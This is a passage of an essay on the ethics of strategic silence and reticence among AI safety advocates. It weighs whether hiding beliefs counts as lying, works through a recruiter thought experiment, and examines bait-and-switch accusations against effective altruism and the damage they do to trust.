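In October 2023 Connor Leahy and Gabriel Alfour of the AI company Conjecture published *Lying is Cowardice, not Strategy*. They had talked to safety researchers, investors and politicians about halting the development of artificial general intelligence, and had often heard that a halt would be good but was not feasible. Those who said this argued that anyone who called for a halt would lose credibility on feasible measures, so it was better to be tactical while avoiding outright lies.

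Leahy and Alfour replied that concealing one's views is lying if it predictably leaves others with false beliefs, whatever the speaker intends. Their main example was support for responsible scaling policies, under which a company keeps building more powerful models as long as it meets safety conditions it sets for itself. Some people loudly endorsed these policies while privately believing that a saner world would stop altogether. As a result, Leahy and Alfour wrote, outsiders kept telling them that most of the safety community disagreed with them.

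Leahy and Alfour also argued that when many people stay silent, speaking out becomes riskier for the few who do. They wrote that people who feel trapped by the Overton window are the Overton window. In a made-up example, 60 of 100 safety researchers privately want a halt, but only five say so. A politician who asks around will conclude that 5% of the field wants one and will see the five as extremists. If all 60 spoke, each would be stating the majority view. By keeping quiet, the other 55 protect their own credibility but reduce that of the five.

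This argument holds whether or not silence counts as lying, and it is the strongest part of the post. But it supports joint statements better than lone ones. If one more researcher speaks up alone, the politician's estimate rises only from 5% to 6%, and that researcher is seen as another extremist. Leahy and Alfour accepted that honest people would suffer at first. They hoped that prominent organisations would speak together, followed by safety staff at the AI companies and then by company leaders who agreed. Five months earlier, the Center for AI Safety's one-sentence statement had applied the same logic to the milder claim that extinction was a risk worth taking seriously.

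Leahy and Alfour went further than most advocates of candour, saying that people should be honest even if they thought it would raise the chance of doom. They also gave practical reasons, writing that tactical silence has more unintended effects than people expect and that junior people copy leaders who practise it.

### Is hiding a belief a lie?

In the most upvoted comment on the post, a reader whom others called Daniel accused it of winning the argument by how it defined lying. He wrote that most people would call hiding a belief misleading, or at most a "lie by omission", and that whether this is as bad as a lie is debatable. Calling it a lie, he argued, left the other side defending something that sounds indefensible.

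He also denied that backing a second-best policy is deceitful. Someone who wants a minimum wage of $20 an hour can honestly campaign for $15 because it has a better chance of passing, he argued, unless they are dishonest elsewhere about preferring $20.

The comparison works well for what a speaker asks people to do, but less well for the reasons the speaker gives. A recruiter who would most like a student to work on loss of control, but expects a refusal, can honestly propose a robustness project instead. But if the campaigner says that $15 is the ideal wage, or a recruiter says that content filters are the whole point, the listener is misled about what the speaker thinks. The people Leahy and Alfour had in mind fell somewhere in between. They had not denied wanting a halt, but they had praised the alternative so prominently that listeners concluded they didn't want one.

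Most philosophers would side with Daniel on what the word "lying" means. Carson argues in *Lying, deception, and related concepts* that every reasonable definition of lying requires an insincere statement. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy does list a few writers who count withholding information with intent to deceive as lying, but Leahy and Alfour said that intent was irrelevant.

Another reader thought the complaint was pedantic and was troubled that the community's favourite response to a proposal with such large implications was about its wording. Daniel replied that loaded terms make it harder for people to work out what is true.

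Alfour defended the broad definition of lying in a later essay. He defined a lie as "anti-information", which predictably makes people more wrong about the world or about what the speaker believes. This includes omission and misdirection. He accepted that some lies are justified, such as lying to a murderer who asks where a friend is hiding, and that others are harmless, such as bluffing in a game. He also thought that people can lie by accident, and that they should be free to lie about their private lives. He used the word "liar" only for someone with a predictable pattern of lying, and did not mean it as a judgment of the whole person.

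Some of his readers objected. One asked him for his five most controversial political opinions, since under his definition he had no right to withhold them. Another pointed out that professionals know many things they have promised not to disclose. A third asked who has to predict the false belief. If the speaker has to, nobody can lie by accident, and if the listener can, the listener will discount what the speaker says and won't be fooled.

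Alfour's explanation makes his definition more coherent, but it also weakens his accusation. The 2023 post, which used the phrase "lying for personal gain", relied on the word's usual implication of wrongdoing. If lies can also be accidental, harmless or justified, showing that someone lied in Alfour's sense does not by itself show that they did anything wrong.

### Four recruiters and one student

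Imagine four recruiters who each put the chance that AI causes human extinction at 20%. Because of that fear, each chose the same project to offer a doctoral student: making image classifiers harder to fool. All four truthfully say that the project has funding, should lead to publications and will improve content filters.

Ines first tells the student about her 20% and how the project bears on it. Jonas spends an hour on classifiers and mentions his fear at the end, before the student has to decide. Kavya never brings it up, but would answer honestly if the student asked. When the student asks Martin whether this is about AI killing everyone, he says no, he just finds classifiers interesting.

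Three tests help to distinguish adapting a message from deception. Would the recruiter answer truthfully if asked about what was left out? Would the student object on learning of the omission? Would the omitted fact have changed the student's decision? The table gives the results for a student who knows little about AI safety.

| Recruiter | Truthful if asked? | Would the student object later? | Could the student have decided differently if told? |
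|---|---|---|---|
| Ines | Yes | No | The student was told |
| Jonas | Yes | Probably not | The student was told |
| Kavya | Yes | Depends on the project | Possibly |
| Martin | No | Yes | Possibly |

Martin lied by any definition. Ines deceived nobody, though she may have lost the student. Jonas adapted his message to his audience, and the student might feel a little handled but learned the relevant fact in time. If Jonas had waited until the student had turned down other offers and moved to a new city, the fact would have come too late to help the student decide.

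Kavya is the hard case, and she passes the first test. OliviaJ takes roughly this position on private matters, and is usually fine with people who volunteer little but answer direct questions honestly. The test is weak because a student has to know enough to ask. Someone who has never heard that people work on classifiers because they fear extinction will not think of the question. If the student asks only why the project matters to Kavya, and Kavya talks about content filters, she is doing what Mary did to John.

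The second test comes from Bok. Fullinwider explains in *Sissela Bok on lying and moral choice in private and public life* that Bok thought people who want to lie find good reasons far too easily, while people who have been lied to hardly ever accept those reasons. She therefore asked whether a reasonable public would accept the lie if it knew the reasons, and advised checking with real people, including some with a different outlook. One of her examples is a headhunter who made up unflattering rumours about job candidates to see how their referees would react. The headhunter was proud of the method and had apparently never imagined being its target.

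Bok designed her test for lies, but it also applies to withholding information. Kavya should test her reasons on machine learning researchers who do not fear extinction, because her friends on LessWrong will accept them too easily. Those researchers might well not mind if the student will spend three years on classifiers and graduate with ordinary papers about them. They would probably object if Kavya meant to steer the project towards superintelligence in its second year, or if she planned to judge its success by a standard she had never mentioned.

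The third test is the most awkward for her. She could disclose her motive in one sentence, so she can't claim she lacked the time. If she left it out because she thought it might put the student off, she believed it could change the student's decision, and in Mahon's terms she was keeping a secret. The same is true of anyone who stays silent to win people over, unless they expect the listener to misunderstand.

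That exception does occur. The researcher who saw the word "Singularity" in 2012 and replied with a critique of Ray Kurzweil had formed a false belief from an accurate label. Kavya may fear that the word "extinction" will make the student think she belongs to a cult, and may believe that staying quiet will leave the student with a more accurate picture of her. This is a good reason to wait until she can explain herself properly, but it does not justify letting the student accept the project without hearing the explanation.

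Students also differ in how much Kavya's motives matter to them. One who only wants a publishable problem in computer vision may not care what she fears. Another may refuse to join anything connected with effective altruism. A third may have worried about superintelligence for years and would have chosen Kavya's project over a rival offer if she had mentioned her own worry. Kavya cannot tell which student she is talking to, and her silence keeps the last two from making an informed choice.

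A student who visits all the recruiters will find Ines the most eccentric, although all four believe the same thing. Jonas softens this impression a little, but Kavya and Martin strengthen it. This is a small-scale example of Leahy and Alfour's argument about silence.

### Scientists' customary reasons

Kavya could reply that scientists do this all the time. A mathematician who loves prime numbers opens a grant application with a paragraph on cryptography, and a biologist who is fond of worms mentions human ageing. A LessWrong commenter with experience of AI research described a related habit in that field. Researchers who cannot test long-term harms directly run a small experiment on a toy model, then introduce it by talking about long-term harms. The commenter compared them to psychologists who want to understand the mind but test 20 undergraduates because that is all they can afford, and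 wrote that academics understand this pattern well.

That shared understanding makes the custom honest. The philosopher Thomas Nagel, whom Mahon quotes, argued that many kinds of reticence are not dishonest because people generally know the conventions behind them. A visitor told by a servant that "Madam is not at home" knows that she may be upstairs. Likewise, an experienced reviewer knows that a paper's first paragraph may not give the author's own reasons for doing the work, and can check the results without knowing those reasons.

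A prospective doctoral student may not know the convention and, unlike someone reviewing a paper, is about to commit several years, relying partly on the recruiter's judgement about which problems will matter. Carson holds that withholding information can be deception if the listener clearly expects to receive it, or if the speaker has promised it or has a professional duty to provide it. Someone who advises students on what to research arguably has such a duty.

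Requiring recruiters to disclose every motive would be too strict. Supervisors choose projects because they want tenure or dislike a rival at another university, and few people think they have to tell their students so. But a rivalry mainly concerns the supervisor. Kavya's fear also concerns the future of the technology the student is about to specialise in, and if she is right, it affects the student as much as her. Academic custom is therefore a better excuse for leaving the author's deepest reason out of a paper's introduction, as *Unsolved Problems in ML Safety* largely did, than for leaving it out of a conversation about someone's career.

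### When the speaker is unsure

All four recruiters had a settled estimate of 20%, which makes them easier to judge than most real people. A recruiter whose estimate moves between 1% and 20% depending on what they read last is not hiding a firm belief if they don't mention a 20% chance of extinction. Stating that figure without qualification might even be dishonest. Shiffrin argues that people who flatly assert a claim they are undecided about are lying, and this applies to confident predictions of doom as much as to confident reassurance.

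Leahy and Alfour noticed that people often fumbled when challenged to say publicly that AI development should stop. They attributed this mostly to politicking, though they found that some of these people wanted to keep racing. Some of the others may not have made up their minds. Habryka raised a similar case with OliviaJ. A senator who had mentioned "apocalyptic risks" from AI asked Jason Matheny, the head of the RAND Corporation, how likely they were and how soon they might come, and Matheny said he didn't know. Habryka thought Matheny was being deliberately vague. He may have been, but many people who have studied the question for years would sincerely give the same answer.

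An outsider can sometimes tell uncertainty from concealment by comparing what a person says to different audiences. Someone who is unsure will also sound unsure among friends. A recruiter who tells friends that the chance of a catastrophe is "about 20%" but tells students "it's hard to say" is hiding something. A recruiter who is unsure can still say so, for example by telling students that they can't rule out a catastrophe and that this is partly why they chose the work.

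## Charges of bait-and-switch and the cost to trust

Critics accuse effective altruism of a bait-and-switch. They say it misled donors and new members for years by attracting them with malaria nets while intending to steer them towards AI. The movement supplied much of AI safety's money and many of its recruits, so the accusation also bears on whether people should believe safety advocates.

### The charge from outside

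Nirit Weiss-Blatt, a communication researcher who writes the newsletter AI Panic, made the bluntest version of the charge in Techdirt's *Effective Altruism's Bait-and-Switch*. She wrote that effective altruism's founders planned "from day one" to mislead donors and new members. In her account, the leaders had always cared most about extinction from AI and used charity for the world's poor to build a good reputation.

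Weiss-Blatt relied on what she calls a dissertation by Mollie Gleiberman, a doctoral student at the University of Antwerp. Many of the passages she quotes appear in a peer-reviewed discussion paper, Gleiberman's *Effective Altruism and the strategic ambiguity of ‘doing good’* (2023). Gleiberman read the movement's websites and forums for four years and did no interviews. She collected more than 12,000 documents and based the paper on 4,836 of them, about a quarter of which came from three forums.

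Gleiberman argued that the movement used the same words to mean different things to different audiences. To newcomers, impartiality meant that a child in a distant country matters as much as a child nearby, while to committed members it mainly meant that people in the distant future matter as much as people alive now. "Doing good" could mean buying malaria nets or paying for someone's machine learning degree. She thought this ambiguity let recruits move gradually from one meaning to the other and let leaders deny having misled anyone. In 2018, the Centre for Effective Altruism, which the movement's founders set up in 2012, described its outreach as a funnel, with a large casual audience at the top and a small committed core at the bottom.

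### What the documents show

The clearest example is a 2011 exchange on Felicifia, a forum for utilitarians. A high-school student noticed that the organisation later called 80,000 Hours always talked about "lives saved" and never about other things to donate to. A pseudonymous leader of Giving What We Can, whose members pledge a tenth of their income to charity, replied that this was exactly right. The leader said the organisation should talk about lives saved in public, "let hardcore members hear about x-risk", and put resources into existential risk later if an excellent opportunity arose.

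Gleiberman also quotes Yudkowsky, who wrote in 2013 that he valued the movement's other causes only because they raised its visibility and brought more people into "the actual plot". In 2015, he said that putting AI in the movement's public face was "just shooting yourself in the foot". Scott Alexander supported charities working on AI risk, but he agreed that year that their supporters should be "kind of quiet about it in public-facing spaces". Jonas Vollmer, who helped run a fundraising group, said in 2018 that the group put long-term causes first but found it much easier to raise money for poverty charities.

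These people openly recommended strategic reticence, and several of them were influential. But the quotations do not show that the founders of the Centre for Effective Altruism planned to deceive anyone. Yudkowsky and Alexander were not among those founders. MacAskill, a co-founder, wrote in 2012 that new members often start with poverty or animal suffering and are later convinced by the arguments about existential risk. He seems to have approved, but he was describing a pattern rather than giving an instruction.

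The best evidence about a founder concerns Nick Beckstead. In 2010 and 2011 he truthfully presented himself to journalists as someone who gave to the distant poor, but didn't tell them that his doctoral thesis was about existential risk. He was speaking as a leader of Giving What We Can's first American chapter, though, and the group's pledge was then explicitly about poverty.

Other insiders also objected publicly to reticence. In 2017 the blogger Ozy Brennan told effective altruists to name whichever cause they thought best, and complained that people who gave only to MIRI were writing introductions full of poverty examples. Jan Kulveit, who joined in 2016, agreed with the core members about AI but was uneasy about the gap between their views and the public material. He compared it, with some exaggeration, to "a conspiracy or a church". Bensinger wasn't sure that malaria nets should be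 the public face, and suggested subjects less strange than AI, such as biosecurity.

Gleiberman gave priority to posts about outreach and communication, so she was bound to find people discussing strategy. She can't show how common this was, or what most newcomers understood. She also wrote that she had no doubt that everyone in the movement sincerely believed they were doing good, and quoted a member who took several years to come round to existential risk but "never felt duped or bait-and-switched". Techdirt omits both points, along with a clause from Yudkowsky's 2015 comment in which he ruled out animal welfare as the movement's public face. In the full comment, he was saying that only help for the poor would make immediate sense to outsiders, not that AI alone needed hiding.

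In a companion paper, *Effective altruism: doing transhumanism better*, Gleiberman calls the movement a "Trojan horse" for transhumanism, the project of using technology to take people beyond their biological limits. Weiss-Blatt uses the same image. It suggests that outsiders could not have discovered the movement's transhumanist aims, which defenders dispute.

### The defence

The movement's concern with AI was never secret. Gleiberman herself says it was "hidden in plain sight". MacAskill discussed existential risk on two public forums in 2012. In 2016 Open Philanthropy made AI safety a priority, and 80,000 Hours began to rank AI at or near the top of its list of the world's most pressing problems. Kulveit learned what the core members thought by going to a conference in Oxford. But someone who had only read MacAskill's magazine columns or watched a talk by Peter Singer would have had no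 reason to look. The movement can therefore still be charged with giving a casual audience the wrong idea, even though it published its views.

Defenders also say that people changed their minds as they met new arguments, which is true of many members. A 2017 survey of the movement noted that newcomers typically put poverty first and moved towards other causes, including AI, as they learned more. The survey cannot show whether they were persuaded by the arguments or followed their new friends. Gleiberman quotes a member who described both influences, saying that the case for the far future seemed well argued and that all the smart people they trusted believed it.

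This defence works less well for some of the founders. Toby Ord was already a researcher at Bostrom's institute in 2007 when he had the idea for Giving What We Can, and he says Bostrom probably told him about existential risk on the day they met in 2003. MacAskill, however, said in 2022 that he had taken a long time to come round to longtermism. Weiss-Blatt points to his remark in 2012 that existential risk dwarfs poverty "if you take the arguments about x-risk seriously". That remark could be consistent with his later account, since a person can accept what an argument implies years before being convinced by it.

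An introduction cannot cover everything, and it makes sense to begin with what the audience already accepts. Someone who gave to the Against Malaria Foundation paid for nets, even if the fundraiser privately thought another cause was more important. But newcomers choosing a career had more at stake, because they were relying on advice about the rest of their working lives. In 2019 one of the movement's own guides for local groups warned that mentioning only poverty and animals could leave people feeling misled when they arrived at an event about something more speculative. It advised organisers to mention a wide range of causes even if they spent most of the time on one.

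### The charge from inside

By 2022 student groups had plenty of money and talked openly about AI, and insiders had begun to complain about pressure rather than concealment. The best-known complaint is Theo Hawking's *Bad Omens in Current Community Building* (2022). Hawking had read much of Yudkowsky's writing before university and should have been an easy recruit, but the local group's offer of a friendly walk with a committee member felt too much like a student religious society. A friend who worked on Bayesian statistics called the movement a cult, though as far as Hawking knew, the friend had never attended an event. According to Hawking, this was the common view among mathematicians at the university.

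Hawking objected to organisers who read from prepared scripts and logged details of their conversations with students in a contact database without asking. One organiser admitted that they would "kind of want to" play any series of moves that would turn a new undergraduate into an AI safety researcher. A friend who raised objections at an introductory course found that the organisers thanked him, gave no satisfying answer, and kept building on the claims he had disputed.

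Hawking thought the cause was organisers' target for "highly engaged" members, which gave them reason to spend their time on an aimless student who was delighted to be told what mattered rather than on a sceptic who wanted to argue. Over time the groups would lose the people best able to notice a mistake. Hawking's rule of thumb was to drop any practice that many people would find creepy if they knew about it, which is close to Bok's test of publicity. Hawking still thought seeking total commitment broadly made sense for AI safety, where one person doing the work was worth more than a hundred machine learning researchers who merely thought it important.

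One organiser in Cambridge estimated that 2,000 to 3,000 people passed by at a fair for new students, and that people at a nearby stall overheard about ten groups of three say effective altruism was a cult. Another commenter thought a few sarcastic teenagers were not reason enough to change much. This commenter added that Hawking had invented the sceptic and the follower, and that one could as easily imagine the sceptic joining and the follower leaving for another stall.

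The main reply came from James, who worked at the Global Challenges Project, a group that supports student organisers. He agreed with most of Hawking's advice but doubted that organisers were chasing a target. He wrote that most had only a few hours a week, and that it was easier to talk to people who already agreed. He remembered that he too had been fervent and unconvincing when he first joined. He warned that organisers in a hurry may reason sloppily or even slip into "deceitfulness", and told them it was not their job to make anyone an effective altruist.

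In *University EA Groups Need Fixing* (2023), a former president of Columbia University's group described how organisers hurry newcomers along. When a newcomer says that AI safety matters most, an excited older member points them to training and internships. To the member, asking for the newcomer's reasons seems less useful, and might even change the newcomer's mind. At the end of one introductory course, two of the five participants named AI safety as the most pressing problem, and neither had any background in AI. *Potential pitfalls in university EA community building*, written by someone who had been around such groups for almost seven years, also suggests that they could turn talented people away, but offers only anecdotes as evidence.

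### An insider's ranking

The harshest judgement came in late 2025, in a discussion on LessWrong. One member wrote that they were proud to belong to the AI safety community as long as it kept to high standards of integrity and honour. Another replied that it did not have much of either. Asked to compare the community with groups that included AI companies, political parties, university departments, religions and the American military, he estimated how much a person dealing with each should fear deliberate deception. He thought only the AI companies and the military warranted more fear than the AI safety community, and added that about half of the community worked for the companies.

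His explanation was that its members are unusually competent and often willing to justify an act by its consequences, so they are good at shaping what other people believe when they set out to. He gave the example of FTX, the cryptocurrency exchange run by Sam Bankman-Fried, one of effective altruism's largest donors, who was convicted of fraud in 2023.

A person who had spent ten years in the community replied that he had never seen people sit down and plan how to manage others' beliefs. He worked for an organisation that tests its explanations of AI risk on volunteers and rewrites whatever confuses them, but also tries to state its real views and doubts. The critic thought most people refined their message in this way without being as open about their views and doubts. When asked whether FTX and one other notorious group showed that such planning was routine, the critic agreed that he had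 not shown his examples to be representative. His ranking is therefore one experienced insider's impression, though it is still surprising that someone who shares the community's fears would tell outsiders to be more on their guard with it than with a political party.

### Whether scientists were misled

A scientist misled by strategic reticence would say something like, "I joined to make classifiers reliable and found out later that my supervisor was trying to prevent extinction." None of these complaints quite matches that. The people Techdirt quotes as uneasy or misled had come through effective altruism, not a technical safety programme. The closest case is Sam Hilton, a community organiser, who felt that his careers adviser at 80,000 Hours had "a hidden agenda" to push him into AI.

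A data scientist who replied to Hawking was closer in profession to the recruits the field wanted, because she had expertise in machine learning. When she first looked into effective altruism, she read about malaria, poverty and factory farming. When she returned a few years later, she heard only about AI safety, and she asked whether the movement cared about anything else. She objected to hype and groupthink but did not say that anyone had deceived her, and she had just signed up for an introductory course.

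The technical programmes also tended to disclose more in advance. One series of all-expenses-paid workshops in California was called AI Risk for Computer Scientists, so applicants knew roughly what they would be discussing. Gates's 2022 invitation to researchers did leave out AI safety, but Gates raised it within the hour.

The charge that scientists in particular were misled is therefore unproven. A lack of complaints would not refute it, because a recruit who never learns the motive would not know to complain, and one who comes to share it may not mind. An experiment with calls like Arkose's would provide better evidence, because the experimenters would ask participants whether they felt misled.

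### How trust is lost

Reticence can damage trust when outsiders read what insiders said about strategy. This has certainly happened with the Felicifia exchange, which took place on a small forum that has been inactive since 2014. Gleiberman quoted it in 2023, and Weiss-Blatt later brought it to Techdirt's much wider readership. The pseudonymous leader was advising a teenager about an organisation that had barely started, and more than a decade later the advice served as evidence against a whole movement. Hendrycks's explanation of why his team left the term "AGI" out of a paper is just as public, but any claim that it made machine learning researchers trust him less is conjecture.

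People who have read such advice may then discount what the same community says sincerely. As a small example, Gleiberman knew that the Centre for Effective Altruism coached members on how to talk to journalists, so she expected interviews to be less candid than forum posts and did not seek any. Her reading of Oliver Habryka is another example. In 2021 he wrote that he didn't want effective altruism to drop its other causes mainly because this would break "implicit promises" to the outside world. Gleiberman and Weiss-Blatt both present this as a concern for the movement's public image. He may have meant it that way, but an honest person would also want to keep a promise, and after years of talk about public faces he could not expect critics to assume that honesty was his motive.

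Nobody has measured this effect among scientists, but a calculation with invented numbers shows whom it would hurt. Suppose 50 of 100 recruiters want only to make AI reliable, and the other 50 also fear extinction. If everyone is candid, a student who hears only about reliability can be sure that the recruiter has no other motive. If 40 of the worried recruiters also talk only about reliability, 90 recruiters give the same account, but only 50 of them (56%) are telling the student everything. The student then has good reason to doubt even an engineer who never thought about extinction. Researchers such as Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh, who think engineering language describes the field accurately, would lose trust because other recruiters were reticent.

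Reticence can also leave allies unsure what the field believes. In a mild case, Bensinger misjudged how worried MacAskill was. Open statements of concern are also an unreliable guide to belief when they can attract funding. *A high integrity/epistemics political coalition?* (2025) recalls people saying, when FTX was handing out grants, that anyone could get free money by claiming to care about the right causes. It concludes that donors cannot keep funding people just because they have "mouthed the words 'AI Safety'".

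Singer, who gave effective altruism much of its early credibility through a talk, a book and an online course, is the most striking example of an ally who misunderstood. According to Gleiberman, he apparently took the younger leaders' interest in AI and existential risk for a thought experiment, not a cause they endorsed. He covers the subject in the last chapter of his 2015 book, where he tells readers to "never mind" if they find that such discussions lead in strange directions. Since 2019 he has expressed growing alarm at how much of the movement's attention the subject takes up.
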